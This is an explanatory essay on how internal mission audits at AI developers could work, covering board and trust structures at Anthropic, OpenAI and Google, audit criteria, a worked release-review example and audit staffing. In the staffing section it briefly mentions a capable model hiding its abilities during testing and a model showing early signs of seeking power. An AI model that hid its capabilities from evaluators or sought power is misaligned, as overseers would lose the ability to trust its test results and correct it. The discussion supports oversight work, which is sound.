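# Internal mission audits at AI companies: how they would work, what makes them independent, and whether they catch drift early

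## What a mission audit is, and who would receive it

An internal mission audit is a recurring check of whether a company keeps to its stated purpose and published promises. The auditors, who may be employees or outside contractors, work for the company rather than a regulator and report to its board. Such audits matter for AI developers because several of the largest say they exist to benefit humanity, while raising and spending money on a scale that could distort any company's purpose. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, reported proceeds of $81 billion and deals that commit the company to spending $900 billion on computing and infrastructure in the coming years. Critics argue that such commercial pressure pulls companies away from their missions. A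 mission audit would help a board check whether they are right.

A company's *mission* is the purpose stated in its charter or founding documents. A *commitment* is a specific published promise about how the company will carry out that mission, such as a promise to test each model for dangerous abilities before release. A *breach* is conduct that violates a commitment still in force. A *weakening* is a change to a commitment that allows conduct it used to forbid. *Mission drift* is a lasting movement of conduct or commitments away from the mission, often in small steps.

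Suppose the founders of a town swimming pool wrote that it exists so that every local child can learn to swim, and its trustees promise ten hours of free lessons a week to serve that purpose. If the manager runs only eight because a sports club pays well for the lanes, that is a breach. If the trustees then cut the promise to eight hours on the manager's advice, that is a weakening, and the manager is back within the rules. If they cut it to six hours the next year and later to three, each time giving a plausible reason about heating bills, the pool has drifted from its purpose, even though the manager kept the promise then in force in most weeks.

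In a mission audit of the pool, someone who does not answer to the manager would visit each year and compare the timetable with the promise, and the promise with the founders' purpose. An auditor who looked only at the timetable would have passed the pool nearly every year. One problem is that the findings would go to the trustees, who approved every cut.

### Internal audit as a corporate function

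Large companies already have a team that does a similar job. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, distinguishes two meanings of "internal audit". Loosely, it means any audit by an organisation's own staff, but in corporate governance it means a specific function that evaluates whether the company's risk management, controls and governance processes are adequate and effective. This function is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, usually to its audit committee. Its head is typically called the chief audit executive.

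The team gives the board *assurance*, which is a conclusion, backed by evidence, that a claim is true or a control works, for someone who relies on it. To reach that conclusion, auditors compare what they find against standards called *audit criteria*. A mission auditor would use the mission and the commitments as criteria, much as a financial auditor uses recognised accounting rules.

Boards want such a team because they otherwise depend on management for most of what they know. Outside directors work part-time, and executives may tell them what they want to hear. Schuett describes this as a principal-agent problem, in which overseers know less than the people they oversee. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are. The chief audit executive tells the board how far it can trust that assessment, and might report that the method behind it is flawed.

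In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Schuett cites the episode to show how much gaps in a board's information can matter, but concedes that it is hard to tell what an internal audit team would have changed.

The Three Lines Model, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors, is the usual way to describe who manages and checks risk in an organization. The first line is the operating teams, which make the product and have primary responsibility for managing its risks. The second is support teams with special expertise, such as compliance or security, which help the operating teams but also monitor and challenge them. The third is internal audit, which takes no part in core operations and gives the board an independent view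 of how well the other two are doing their jobs. At an AI developer, the engineers who train and ship a model would be an operating team, and the staff who set the safety tests would probably count as support. Internal auditors would check whether those tests covered the right dangers and whether the results reached the people who decided on the release.

According to Schuett, most listed companies have adopted the model, especially banks and other financial firms, though it has critics. Boards also hear from compliance staff, quality controllers and outside auditors, and when these groups work in isolation, the board can receive overlapping reports while some areas go unexamined. A mission audit would add another report, so it would need to be coordinated with the safety reports and outside model tests that an AI company's board may already receive.

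A mission audit also goes beyond what internal audit normally covers. A company can manage every risk on its register competently and still drift, because its board may deliberately choose a more commercial course, which would not show up as a failed control. Schuett's proposal would extend internal audit part of the way. He suggests that internal auditors could verify whether a developer complies with its *safety framework*, its published policy on which model capabilities are dangerous and what safeguards each requires. He sees a need for this because these frameworks include promises to pause work when safeguards fall short, and a pause would be so costly that staff have strong reasons to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. He adds in a note that internal audit could also evaluate how far companies put their ethics principles into practice. In a mission audit, auditors would evaluate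 how far the company puts its founding purpose into practice, and whether its commitments still serve that purpose.

### Compliance, model evaluations and external audits

A compliance team continuously checks whether staff follow the current rules, and often helps write the procedures it monitors. An auditor periodically examines everyone's work, including the compliance team's. The difference matters most when a company weakens a commitment. Compliance staff would normally do their job by updating their checklist to match the new rule, while a mission auditor would have to ask why the rule changed.

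A model evaluation tests an AI system, for instance to see whether it can find and exploit flaws in software. A mission audit examines the company, and uses evaluations as evidence of whether the company ran the tests it promised, ran them before release, and acted on the results as it had said it would. Schuett notes that the people who develop a model often also evaluate it, at least during training, and that their wish to ship it may lead them, consciously or not, to play down a worrying result. An evaluation report alone would not reveal that they had done so.

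An audit is commonly defined as external if the auditor does not belong to the organisation being audited. Schuett therefore treats METR, a research organisation that has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, as an external auditor, although METR does not consider itself an auditor. He also mentions a rival definition, based on whether the auditor and the company have a contract, under which METR would count as internal. For a mission audit, the more useful test is who commissions the work and who receives the findings. By that test, an outside firm that the board hires and that reports privately to the board is performing an internal mission audit, while a regulator's inspector or an auditor whose opinion goes to the public is not.

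### The missions on paper

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late version of the prospectus for its share sale, gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". OpenAI's mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", where artificial general intelligence roughly means systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Google DeepMind's mission is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity".

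The three similar mission statements differ in legal standing. Anthropic's is in its certificate of incorporation, and Anthropic is a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and a stated public benefit. OpenAI's commercial arm has had the same legal form since October 2025. Google DeepMind belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet, which is an ordinary corporation. DeepMind's mission is a statement by one unit of a much larger business, and Alphabet's directors have no comparable duty to weigh it.

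### Who would receive the findings at Anthropic

At Anthropic, the audit would go to a seven-member board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds a special share that lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counted four trustees and one empty seat in late October. The trustees were the head of a global health charity, who chairs the trust; the head of a national security think tank; former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and a Harvard physicist. Anthropic's board picked the first trustees in 2023, and under the rules the company announced at the time, trustees elect their own successors.

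The seven co-founders control the other three board seats. Through a jointly owned company, they hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of every director the trust does not pick. If most of the co-founders cannot agree on how to vote the share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of the public shareholders. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven in the joint company. Two of the co-founders sit on the board, Dario Amodei as chief executive and Daniela Amodei as president and chair. A mission audit would therefore go to two of the people whose management it examined, and one of them would preside over the discussion. Unlike the trustees, the co-founders also have a lot of money at stake. Lichtenberg puts each co-founder's holding at about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly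 $20 billion at the offering price, though each has pledged to give away 80% of it.

The trust holds a majority of board seats, but a vacancy can leave its directors without a majority of the serving board. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), lists the board as of October 7, before the share sale. One of the trust's four seats had been vacant since a resignation in May. That left three directors whom the trust had chosen and three whom it had not, with the chief executive breaking ties unless he had a conflict of interest. If the board had received a critical audit that month, the trust's directors could not have won a vote on it alone.

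The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, so it influences Anthropic mainly by choosing directors and giving advice, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, a newsletter's reading of the prospectus. The trust does have a right to advance notice of certain major actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, but that is narrower than a right to see audit findings. In early October the trust agreement was still unpublished, as loops complained, so outsiders could not tell whether the trustees had any wider right to information.

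Employees also have a share class, which carries no economic rights and votes only on certain limited matters. Before the prospectus came out, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the plan as a tie-breaking vote on some corporate issues. The vote may matter more than that, because Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the full text that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Public shareholders generally cannot change an outcome by voting, so if the board published an audit, they could do little in response except sell their shares.

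### Who would receive them at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has two boards. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the commercial company and, under a memorandum with California's attorney general, appoints and removes all of the company's directors. On paper, the Foundation is a stronger recipient for an audit than Anthropic's trust, because it controls every seat and exists to pursue the mission. But many of its directors also sit on the commercial board, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). A finding that reached one board would quickly reach the other, but largely the same people would be judging as Foundation directors what they had approved as company directors. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the arrangement is better than earlier proposals but doubts that directors with both roles can ignore the money: "it's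 hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

Two members of the OpenAI Foundation's board are partly outside its overlap with the commercial board. Zico Kolter serves only on the Foundation's board and chairs its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model release. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends commercial board meetings as a non-voting observer. If OpenAI wanted a mission audit to go to someone other than the directors who run the business, Kolter's committee would be the obvious recipient.

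Google has no such body, so an audit of Google DeepMind would go to Alphabet's board. Shareholders elect the board, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. The board's audit committee oversees an internal audit function, so findings already have a way to reach the board. The harder problem is *materiality*, the size or seriousness above which a finding would matter to those who rely on the audit. A broken promise about model testing might matter greatly inside the laboratory but look minor to a committee that also oversees search, advertising, cloud computing and their lawsuits.

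### Whether anyone does this already

Whether a listed company must have an internal audit function depends on its stock exchange. The New York Stock Exchange requires one, though it gives newly listed companies a year to comply and lets companies outsource the work to a firm other than their financial auditor. Nasdaq proposed a similar requirement in 2013 but withdrew it after critical comments, and it has none today. Anthropic (2026) chose Nasdaq for its shares, and Alphabet trades there too. OpenAI does not plan to go public until 2027, and the New York rule will apply to it only if it lists on that exchange.

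Anthropic also counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from some requirements for independent directors but not from the requirement for an independent audit committee. That committee would be a natural first recipient of a mission audit. However, even the New York rule concerns risk management and internal control, so a company could satisfy it with a team that never read the charter.

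No leading AI company has publicly described a full mission audit, in which independent auditors regularly test both its conduct and its commitments against its mission and report to the board. Anthropic issues a Public Benefit Report, but this is the company's own account of itself, which an audit would check. Schuett found that frontier developers did not seem to have even an ordinary internal audit function, though he noted that he had only public information and that companies might have such structures without announcing them, or under other names. His survey also predates Anthropic's listing, and companies often build an internal audit team as they prepare to sell shares.

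Mission audits may exist even though none has been published. Internal auditors write for boards, which rarely release the reports, and Stokel-Walker quotes Aprill on how little these companies must disclose about their governance. An outsider can infer almost nothing from a company's silence about whether it has an internal audit team. Silence is somewhat better evidence that a company has not had a full mission audit, because a company that had one would have strong reason to advertise it.

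## Turning a mission into criteria an auditor can test

A company that commissioned a mission audit would first have to tell its auditors what to measure, because the mission is too vague to test directly. Suppose an AI developer releases a model that speeds up drug research and puts thousands of translators out of work. Two honest and competent auditors could disagree about whether the release benefited humanity. They might weigh the effects on patients and translators differently, consider different time spans, or make different guesses about what a rival would have released if the company had held back. They could not settle any of these disagreements by checking the company's records.

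### What makes criteria suitable

Accountants met this problem when companies asked them to check claims about things other than money, such as pollution. Under the main international standard for such work, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an auditor may accept a job only if the criteria are suitable. *SAAEPS 1* (2018), from South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, lists suitable criteria among the preconditions for checking a sustainability report, along with a rational purpose and an appropriate subject. A company's own audit team could ignore a standard written for outside practitioners, but the company's board would have little reason to trust conclusions drawn from unsuitable criteria.

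According to ciferi's *What are criteria (in assurance)?*, a glossary for auditors, established criteria are presumed suitable, but criteria a company wrote itself are not. No established criteria exist for benefiting humanity, so a mission auditor would have to show that the company's own criteria pass five tests. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, defines all five.

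*Relevant* criteria lead to conclusions that help the audit's readers make decisions. "Benefit humanity" is what the directors ultimately care about, but a verdict that humanity had benefited would not help them decide whether to delay a model or rewrite a policy.

*Completeness* means that the criteria omit nothing that could affect the conclusion. A phrase as broad as "benefit humanity" omits nothing, but the company can leave things out when it replaces the phrase with a list. According to ciferi, criteria fail this test most often, because a list can look well defined and still have gaps. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, an essay critical of Anthropic, says the company has never made clear how it would decide to stop building more powerful models. If that is right, a list drawn only from the company's existing promises would miss one of the most important decisions it could face.

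*Reliability* means that similarly qualified auditors would reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. The mission fails this test, as the case of the translators shows.

*Neutrality* means freedom from bias. The people interpreting the mission might be biased even though its wording favours nobody. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that most of the company's mission work, such as safety research, biomedical research and discounts for non-profits, also has for-profit value. An auditor who counted all of it as public benefit would credit the company for ordinary marketing.

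*Understandability* means that the criteria lead to clear conclusions. A criterion based on the words "benefit" and "humanity" fails this test, even though the words are familiar, because someone who read that a company had passed would not know what the auditor had checked.

Even the mission's wording can change. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, compared Anthropic's certificates of incorporation and found that the 2021 version used the phrase "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while every later version up to 2024 used "the long term benefit of humanity". An auditor would struggle to say whether the company must do more or less under the new wording.

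### From mission to commitments

Auditors can get around this problem by auditing more specific things that serve the mission. The company breaks the mission down into commitments. For each commitment, the auditor chooses *indicators*, which are observable facts that would differ depending on whether the company had kept it. The auditor then identifies the records that would reveal those facts and sets a materiality threshold, which is how serious a lapse must be before the board needs to know. Each step makes the question easier to answer but takes it further from what the founders cared about, so the auditor should write down the reason for each step.

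Some commitments are too vague for an auditor to test. On its Transparency Hub, a web page about its voluntary commitments, Anthropic lists techniques that it "may employ" to assess risks, and no conduct could violate that. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that the company's safety framework has it "work towards a practice of" seeking outside review of its risk reports, which it could do for years without a single review. The hub also includes a promise that an auditor could test by checking dates. Anthropic says it will publish a risk report every three to six months and share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

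A single announcement can mix the two kinds. In October 2026, Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a new public benefit fund, subject to stockholders' approval, and anyone with access to the share register could check that. It also said it would add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, but at the board's discretion, so the board could withhold those shares without breaking a promise.

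An auditor can learn little from checking some commitments, even precise ones. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. The method had to match or beat all the outsiders in the company's bug bounty programme, which pays people to find such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives this test and a target date of January 1, 2027, and records that the company met the goal in October. An auditor could examine the comparison with outsiders. Another goal was to write an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve the company's safeguards. Anthropic (2026) counted this goal as complete once its leadership received the report in March. An auditor could confirm that the report exists, but that would not show whether the safeguards had improved.

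### A worked example

A developer might promise not to release any model before the required safety review, because a released model can do irreversible harm. The auditor would note that reason, which would matter if the company later changed the promise.

Each important term then needs a definition. *Release* could mean the moment anyone outside the company can first use the model, including a customer with early access. Use by the company's own staff is a harder case. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) recounts a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that one of Anthropic's two safety frameworks has no binding provisions on internal use. An auditor who counted only outside use as release would leave the same gap. *Required review* could mean every test that the company had to run on the model under the safety framework in force on the day of release. *Before*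 would mean that the tests had finished and had covered the version the company released, and that a named person had read the results and approved the release.

These definitions give the auditor three indicators for each release: the time between approval and first outside access, any difference between the tested and released versions, and the number of tests that staff skipped or waived. The auditor would examine:

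- server logs, which show when each model first answered a request from outside;
- test results, with a digital fingerprint of the version tested;
- the signed approval and the minutes of the release meeting;
- waivers, and messages between testers and managers in the days before release;
- complaints from staff, who at Anthropic have an anonymous channel for reporting suspected violations of its safety commitments.

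The auditor should start with the server logs rather than the safety team's files, because a model that was never reviewed might not appear in those files. A developer makes few enough releases that the auditor could check every one.

Suppose the logs show 14 releases in a year, and 11 of them raise no problems. In the first of the other three, the approver signed the form two days late, but an email shows that she had read the results and agreed beforehand. In the second, engineers retrained the model after the tests and released the new version without repeating the tests. In the third, a large customer got access to the model five days before its biological weapons test finished, though the test found no danger.

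Financial auditors usually express materiality as a sum of money, often a percentage of profit. A percentage would not work here, because one bad release could do more harm than all the others together. Instead, the auditor would decide in advance which kinds of lapses count as material exceptions. These might include any release before testing for catastrophic harm is finished, any release of an untested version unless the changes were shown beforehand to be harmless, and any minor lapse that keeps recurring.

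By that rule, the late form is a record-keeping fault for a manager to fix. The early access is a material exception and goes to the board even though the result was clean, because nobody knew the result when the customer got access. The retrained model is also a material exception unless the engineers can produce an analysis from before the release.

This criterion does well on reliability, since another auditor with the same logs would probably find the same two exceptions. It is less complete, because even a worthless test would satisfy it by finishing on time. The auditor would need a separate criterion for the quality of the tests.

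### Why checking for breaches is not enough

So far the auditor has asked only whether the company kept its commitments. In a mission audit, the auditor also has to ask whether the company weakened those commitments and whether its conduct served the mission.

Suppose the developer responds to the audit by dropping the biological weapons test from the required list and allowing "minor" retraining without new tests. The next year it behaves exactly as before. An auditor who looks only for breaches now finds none, so the company's record goes from two material exceptions to clean, although its safeguards are no better and it has abandoned two promises. An audit limited to breaches can therefore pass a company that has drifted. It may even encourage drift, because rewriting a promise is often easier than keeping it.

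The auditor can check whether commitments have been weakened by comparing this year's conduct with last year's promises. The company needs to explain any conduct that the old text prohibited but the new one allows. It may have a good reason, such as having dropped a test that no longer distinguished between models or having replaced it with a better one. The auditor would report who proposed the change, what reasons they gave, and whether anything had replaced the lost protection.

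Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, raised the possibility of such changes in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report on Anthropic's share sale (Ortutay, 2026). She asked whether Anthropic and OpenAI would rethink some of their models' guardrails as they face more competition, including from open-source Chinese models that are likely to answer almost anything. If the companies changed their published rules first, they could loosen those guardrails without breaking any of the rules.

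The hardest question is whether conduct served the mission, and people who know the facts well can still disagree about it. Calvin's complaint about internal use was one of nine criticisms he made of Anthropic's conduct over the previous year. Others concerned deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and a revised safety framework that dropped some unilateral promises to slow down or stop. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, answered with his own list of choices that had helped safety and cost the company money, including supporting California's AI safety law, putting strict biological safeguards on its models, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He described several of Calvin's items as ordinary business, admitted some mistakes, and defended the framework changes as necessary for flexibility. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei also acknowledged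 that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each decision on his list.

Both men chose their own examples and had no agreed way to weigh one against another. An auditor would not have one either, but could at least stop either side from choosing the examples. The auditor would list every major decision that year in which the mission conflicted with revenue, then report what the company chose, what it knew at the time and what reasons it recorded. These decisions matter most if Kreps is right that the real test comes when public benefit becomes costly. The result would be a reasoned opinion, and the board should have less confidence in it than in a finding about server logs.

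### Anthropic's five pillars

In the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei, the company's president, writes that the report, which will appear annually, sets out how Anthropic defines success against its charter. The report is organised around five goals, or *pillars*, and a summary page, Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), defines each in one line. The table pairs each pillar with something an auditor could measure and with the outsiders whose choices would also affect the result.

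| Pillar | Possible indicator | Outsiders who affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| The technical problems of AI safety are solved | How often testers get past safeguards against severe harm | Other developers, academic researchers |
| AI safety is a universal practice backstopped by law | Share of leading developers with a legal duty to follow a safety framework | Legislators, regulators, rivals |
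| AI strengthens democracy and global stability | Gap between the best models from democracies and from other countries | Governments, rivals |
| AI expands prosperity and human flourishing | Growth in output and household income | Employers, workers, governments |
| AI's benefits are shared by everyone | Use of AI by country and income group | Governments, schools, internet providers |

The spread of safety laws and the distribution of AI use are fairly easy to measure. The safety pillar is much harder to measure because there is no agreed test for when its technical problems are "solved". The company defines "solved" as being able to develop and deploy powerful AI without severe, irreversible harms, but a few years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence of that. The democracy and prosperity pillars each combine measurable goals, such as a lead in AI or economic growth, with much vaguer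 ones, such as promoting peace or empowering every person to pursue a good life.

As worded, all five pillars describe the state of the world rather than Anthropic's conduct. The company could lobby against a good law that passes anyway, and the pillar on safety law would still show progress. Daniela Amodei acknowledges part of this difficulty when she writes that the company directly controls outcomes in only some areas. Auditors of sustainability reports have a similar problem with information that only a company's suppliers hold. New Zealand's External Reporting Board says such obstacles do not reduce an auditor's duty to gather enough evidence, and an auditor who cannot gather enough may have to qualify the conclusion.

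Pairing each pillar with a commitment about Anthropic's own conduct would help. For the pillar on safety law, the company could promise that its private lobbying will match its public position, and an auditor could check its letters and draft bills against that promise. The result might be uncomfortable, because another of Calvin's criticisms was that Anthropic had given Congress a draft bill that would override significant parts of state AI law.

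The pillars also aren't neutral, because commercial success can count as progress on several of them. If Anthropic sells more of the world's best models, the democracies' lead in AI grows, and if businesses buy them to raise output, prosperity grows too. Selling useful things can do good, but a measure that rises with sales is a poor way to find out whether pursuing sales has pulled a company away from its mission.

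The foreword's examples show the same difficulty. Daniela Amodei reports that defenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software, and that the World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its Ebola situation report in under an hour instead of up to a day. An auditor could verify both claims, but to measure benefit fairly, the auditor would also have to count how many of the flaws were fixed and how many attacks were carried out with the same models.

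Anthropic chose the pillars itself. Delaware law requires public benefit corporations to report on their public benefit but largely lets the board choose the measures. The public might have chosen differently. In a survey that Anthropic published, only 15% of Americans said they trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. Asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% picked legal liability for harm and 44% picked putting safety before growth. No pillar, as worded, covers whether Anthropic itself put safety before growth.

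The report closes with a commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic (2026) describes the trust's job as holding the company to its mission. Trustees with no financial stake have less reason than managers to flatter the company, but their commentary would count as assurance only if they, or someone working for them, had tested the evidence and stated a conclusion. They have some means of doing this, since they receive the company's risk reports and the unredacted version of its safety roadmap, and they could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but had not, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026). They could probably add more by approving the indicators at the start of the year than by commenting on the results at the end.

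### How much to leave to judgement

Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic's governance structure gives it wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it benefits society. Kreps objects that people in a Silicon Valley "bubble" really think their work is good for humanity, so they might not ask the right questions about how to measure public benefit. Sincere managers could choose flattering measures without noticing, and an internal auditor from the same circles might not notice either.

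A fixed checklist would soon be out of date in a field that changes every few months. A list written a year ago might require tests that every current model passes and omit dangers that nobody had seen yet. It could also discourage good decisions. Dario Amodei counts a delay in releasing Mythos, one of the company's most capable models, among its costly choices for safety, but a checklist that covered only required tests would give no credit for a delay beyond them. His argument for flexibility therefore has some merit, although a company drifting from its mission would make the same argument.

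Judgement is most justified in deciding what the mission means. It is much less justified in deciding how to measure a particular promise, and managers should almost never choose the measure after they have seen the results. A board could therefore fix the commitments, indicators and materiality thresholds before the year begins. It could allow changes during the year, but only with a dated reason and a report of how the company would have done under the old version. The auditor could still raise serious matters that these criteria missed.

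Publishing the criteria would help too, even if the findings stayed private, because critics could point out gaps in the list before the auditors started work. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that he expects the stock market listing to bring out much more information about Anthropic, partly because investors will ask for it. Investors could ask which measures its board uses to judge whether the company is keeping to its mission.

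## How the audit is planned, staffed and carried out

Once a board has set the criteria, it needs auditors and a plan for what they will examine. The board could hire a firm for a one-off check, but Schuett argues that AI developers need a permanent internal audit team. Most of his argument also applies to mission audits.

### The case for a permanent team

Schuett starts with the ways a developer can be wrong about its own models. It may never test for some dangerous ability, a model may behave differently in the laboratory than in use, or a capable model might hide what it can do during a test. Auditors could compare the company's list of tests with those other developers run. They could try to predict later test results from early ones, which would show how far the results can be trusted. They could also hire outside hackers to attack the company's defences.

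Internal auditors could also be a contact point for whistleblowers. Schuett imagines an engineer who thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, and a research lead who threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer could go to the auditors, who do not answer to the research lead and could take the concern to the board. The information would stay inside the company, which matters if the details could help someone do harm. Schuett admits this is not a typical job for internal auditors. Having such a contact point would be especially useful in a mission audit, because much of the pressure that shifts a company's priorities is never written down.

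Schuett concedes three limits. One is that audits can slow a company down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws that delayed the release by further weeks or months. He argues that such delays can also benefit the company, and points out that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. That shows a rushed launch can be expensive, but not that auditors would have caught the mistakes. A mission audit would delay fewer launches because it mostly covers what the company has already done, but it would still take up busy people's time.

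Another limit is capture, in which senior managers gain informal influence over the auditors who are supposed to check them. The last is that the quality of an audit depends on the auditors' skill, and few people know both auditing and advanced AI. Schuett suggests that companies train some auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing.

He thinks the benefits outweigh these limits, but he has no data from AI companies to show it. The studies he cites come from other industries. They link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors.

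Schuett found no sign of an internal audit team at any frontier developer, but in 2026 OpenAI was recruiting for one that it said it was building "from the ground up". One of its job advertisements, *Operations & Compliance Audit Leader*, lists duties that include auditing treasury, tax, payroll, procurement and regulatory compliance, but not model safety or the mission. *Cybersecurity & Technology Audit Leader* and *Finance & Operations Audit Leader* describe two more senior posts in the same team. OpenAI lists all three jobs under its finance department.

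Anthropic also has an internal audit team. Its job advertisement for a *Head of Business Controls* places the post in that team and puts the holder in charge of financial controls, including those that US law requires of listed companies. Either company could add a mission audit to its existing team's work, but would need to hire different people to do it.

### What to examine

Schuett did not specify what such a team would do from day to day. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out the main choices, starting with three levels at which auditors could work.

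At the *model level*, auditors examine the AI itself, for instance whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect what the model can do. At the *system level*, they examine what surrounds the model, such as access controls, monitoring and the team that responds to incidents. At the *governance level*, they examine how the company makes decisions, including who may approve a release and what the board hears about it.

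Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most and interfere most with releases. Their findings also go out of date fastest, because attackers keep finding new ways past safeguards. Governance audits are the cheapest, since auditors mainly read documents and interview people, and their findings last longest. But a company that is well run only on paper can pass them. The credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and incident policies in 2017, yet its staff left known security flaws unpatched and attackers used them. Gomez and colleagues therefore see value in combining the levels of audit, at a higher total cost.

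A mission audit would work mostly at the governance level, because companies drift through decisions about money, priorities and rules. The auditors would also have to work at the technical levels whenever a commitment depends on a technical fact, such as which version of a model the company tested. They would need to cover commercial choices and changes to the commitments too, which don't fit neatly into any of the three levels.

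Gomez and colleagues rate each level high, medium or low for cost, friction and how quickly its findings go out of date. These ratings are reasonable, but are based on professional standards and argument rather than measurements at an AI company. Nobody has shown, for example, how many weeks a model audit delays a release.

### Who should do the work

A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm to do the whole audit, or combine the two, which auditors call *co-sourcing*. Employees know how the company works and can review confidential information without it leaving the company, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but the company has to share more confidential information than with the other options. The firm may also have a conflict of interest if it sells the company other services.

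Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house chief audit executive who can bring in outside specialists. They cite Monzo, a British online bank that outsourced all its internal audit in 2018 and had moved most of it in-house by 2024. Monzo's case shows that a company can start with outside auditors and build its own team later, but it doesn't show which arrangement finds more problems. They also cite surveys in which people trusted outside assurance more, but greater trust doesn't mean that the assurance is more accurate.

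The security argument against using outsiders is weaker for a mission audit than for a model audit. Budgets, meeting minutes and promotion rules are confidential, and leaking them could move a listed company's share price, but it would not help anyone build a weapon. The auditors could therefore use outsiders most freely on commercial questions, where employees may find it hardest to criticise their own bosses.

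The choice of outsiders is less obvious. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of firm that could check whether a developer follows its safety framework. They judged that the four largest accounting firms know how to run such reviews but know little about frontier AI. Firms that evaluate models, such as METR, have the opposite strengths, so they suggest using both together. They did not rate any firm's ability to judge whether a commercial decision served a company's mission, which neither kind of firm normally does.

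A mission audit team would need several kinds of people:

- The *chief audit executive* proposes the plan, defends it before the board and signs the conclusions.
- *Auditors* choose samples, conduct interviews and keep a record of the evidence that another auditor could follow.
- *Safety researchers* judge whether a test was rigorous, or whether a project labelled "safety" deserved the name.
- *Lawyers* interpret the charter and the directors' duties, and advise staff on what they may disclose.
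- *Commercial specialists*, who have run large budgets or negotiated large contracts, judge what managers say about costs.

The last group is the easiest to forget. Suppose managers say that delaying a release by two months would have lost the company a major customer. Someone who has negotiated such deals would ask for the contract and check whether the customer could have left. Without that person, the auditors would have to accept management's estimate of what the mission costs.

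The lawyers should not come from the company's legal department, whose job is to defend the company. Homewood and colleagues note that using a law firm can bring findings under attorney-client privilege, which in many jurisdictions protects them from disclosure in court. This protection might make managers more candid, but it could also discourage the board from sharing the findings with anyone else, since doing so could forfeit it.

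### Cooling-off periods

Because so few people have the right skills, the company would be tempted to borrow auditors from its own safety and policy teams. Those auditors might then review their own work. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) call this danger self-review bias, the tendency to overlook mistakes in one's own work. Under the standards, auditors may not assess specific activities they used to be responsible for, and their objectivity is presumed to be impaired for 12 months after that responsibility ended. Someone outside the audit team must oversee any audit of an activity that the chief audit executive runs.

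A twelve-month cooling-off period may be enough for a technical check, because a developer can replace its models and many of its tests within a year. It's too short for a mission audit, which compares today's commitments with those of several years ago. A policy researcher who drafted a promise in 2024 and joined the auditors in 2026 would have completed the cooling-off period but would still be judging their own text. A better rule would also permanently bar people from reviewing any commitment they drafted or any decision they took part in. They could still explain, as witnesses, what they had meant.

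### How big a team

There is no established benchmark for the size of a mission audit team. Large banks are a poor guide because their hundreds of internal auditors cover loans, trading and branches in many countries, while a mission audit might cover a few dozen important decisions a year.

Gomez and colleagues give a sample plan that allows 100 days of work for each of two model audits and 80 for an audit of how the company responds to incidents. These figures are illustrative and don't come from real audits, but they offer a rough starting point. A mission audit team doing eight audits a year at 80 to 100 days each would need 640 to 800 days of work. With about 180 working days per person after holidays and training, that comes to four or five people, plus the chief audit executive.

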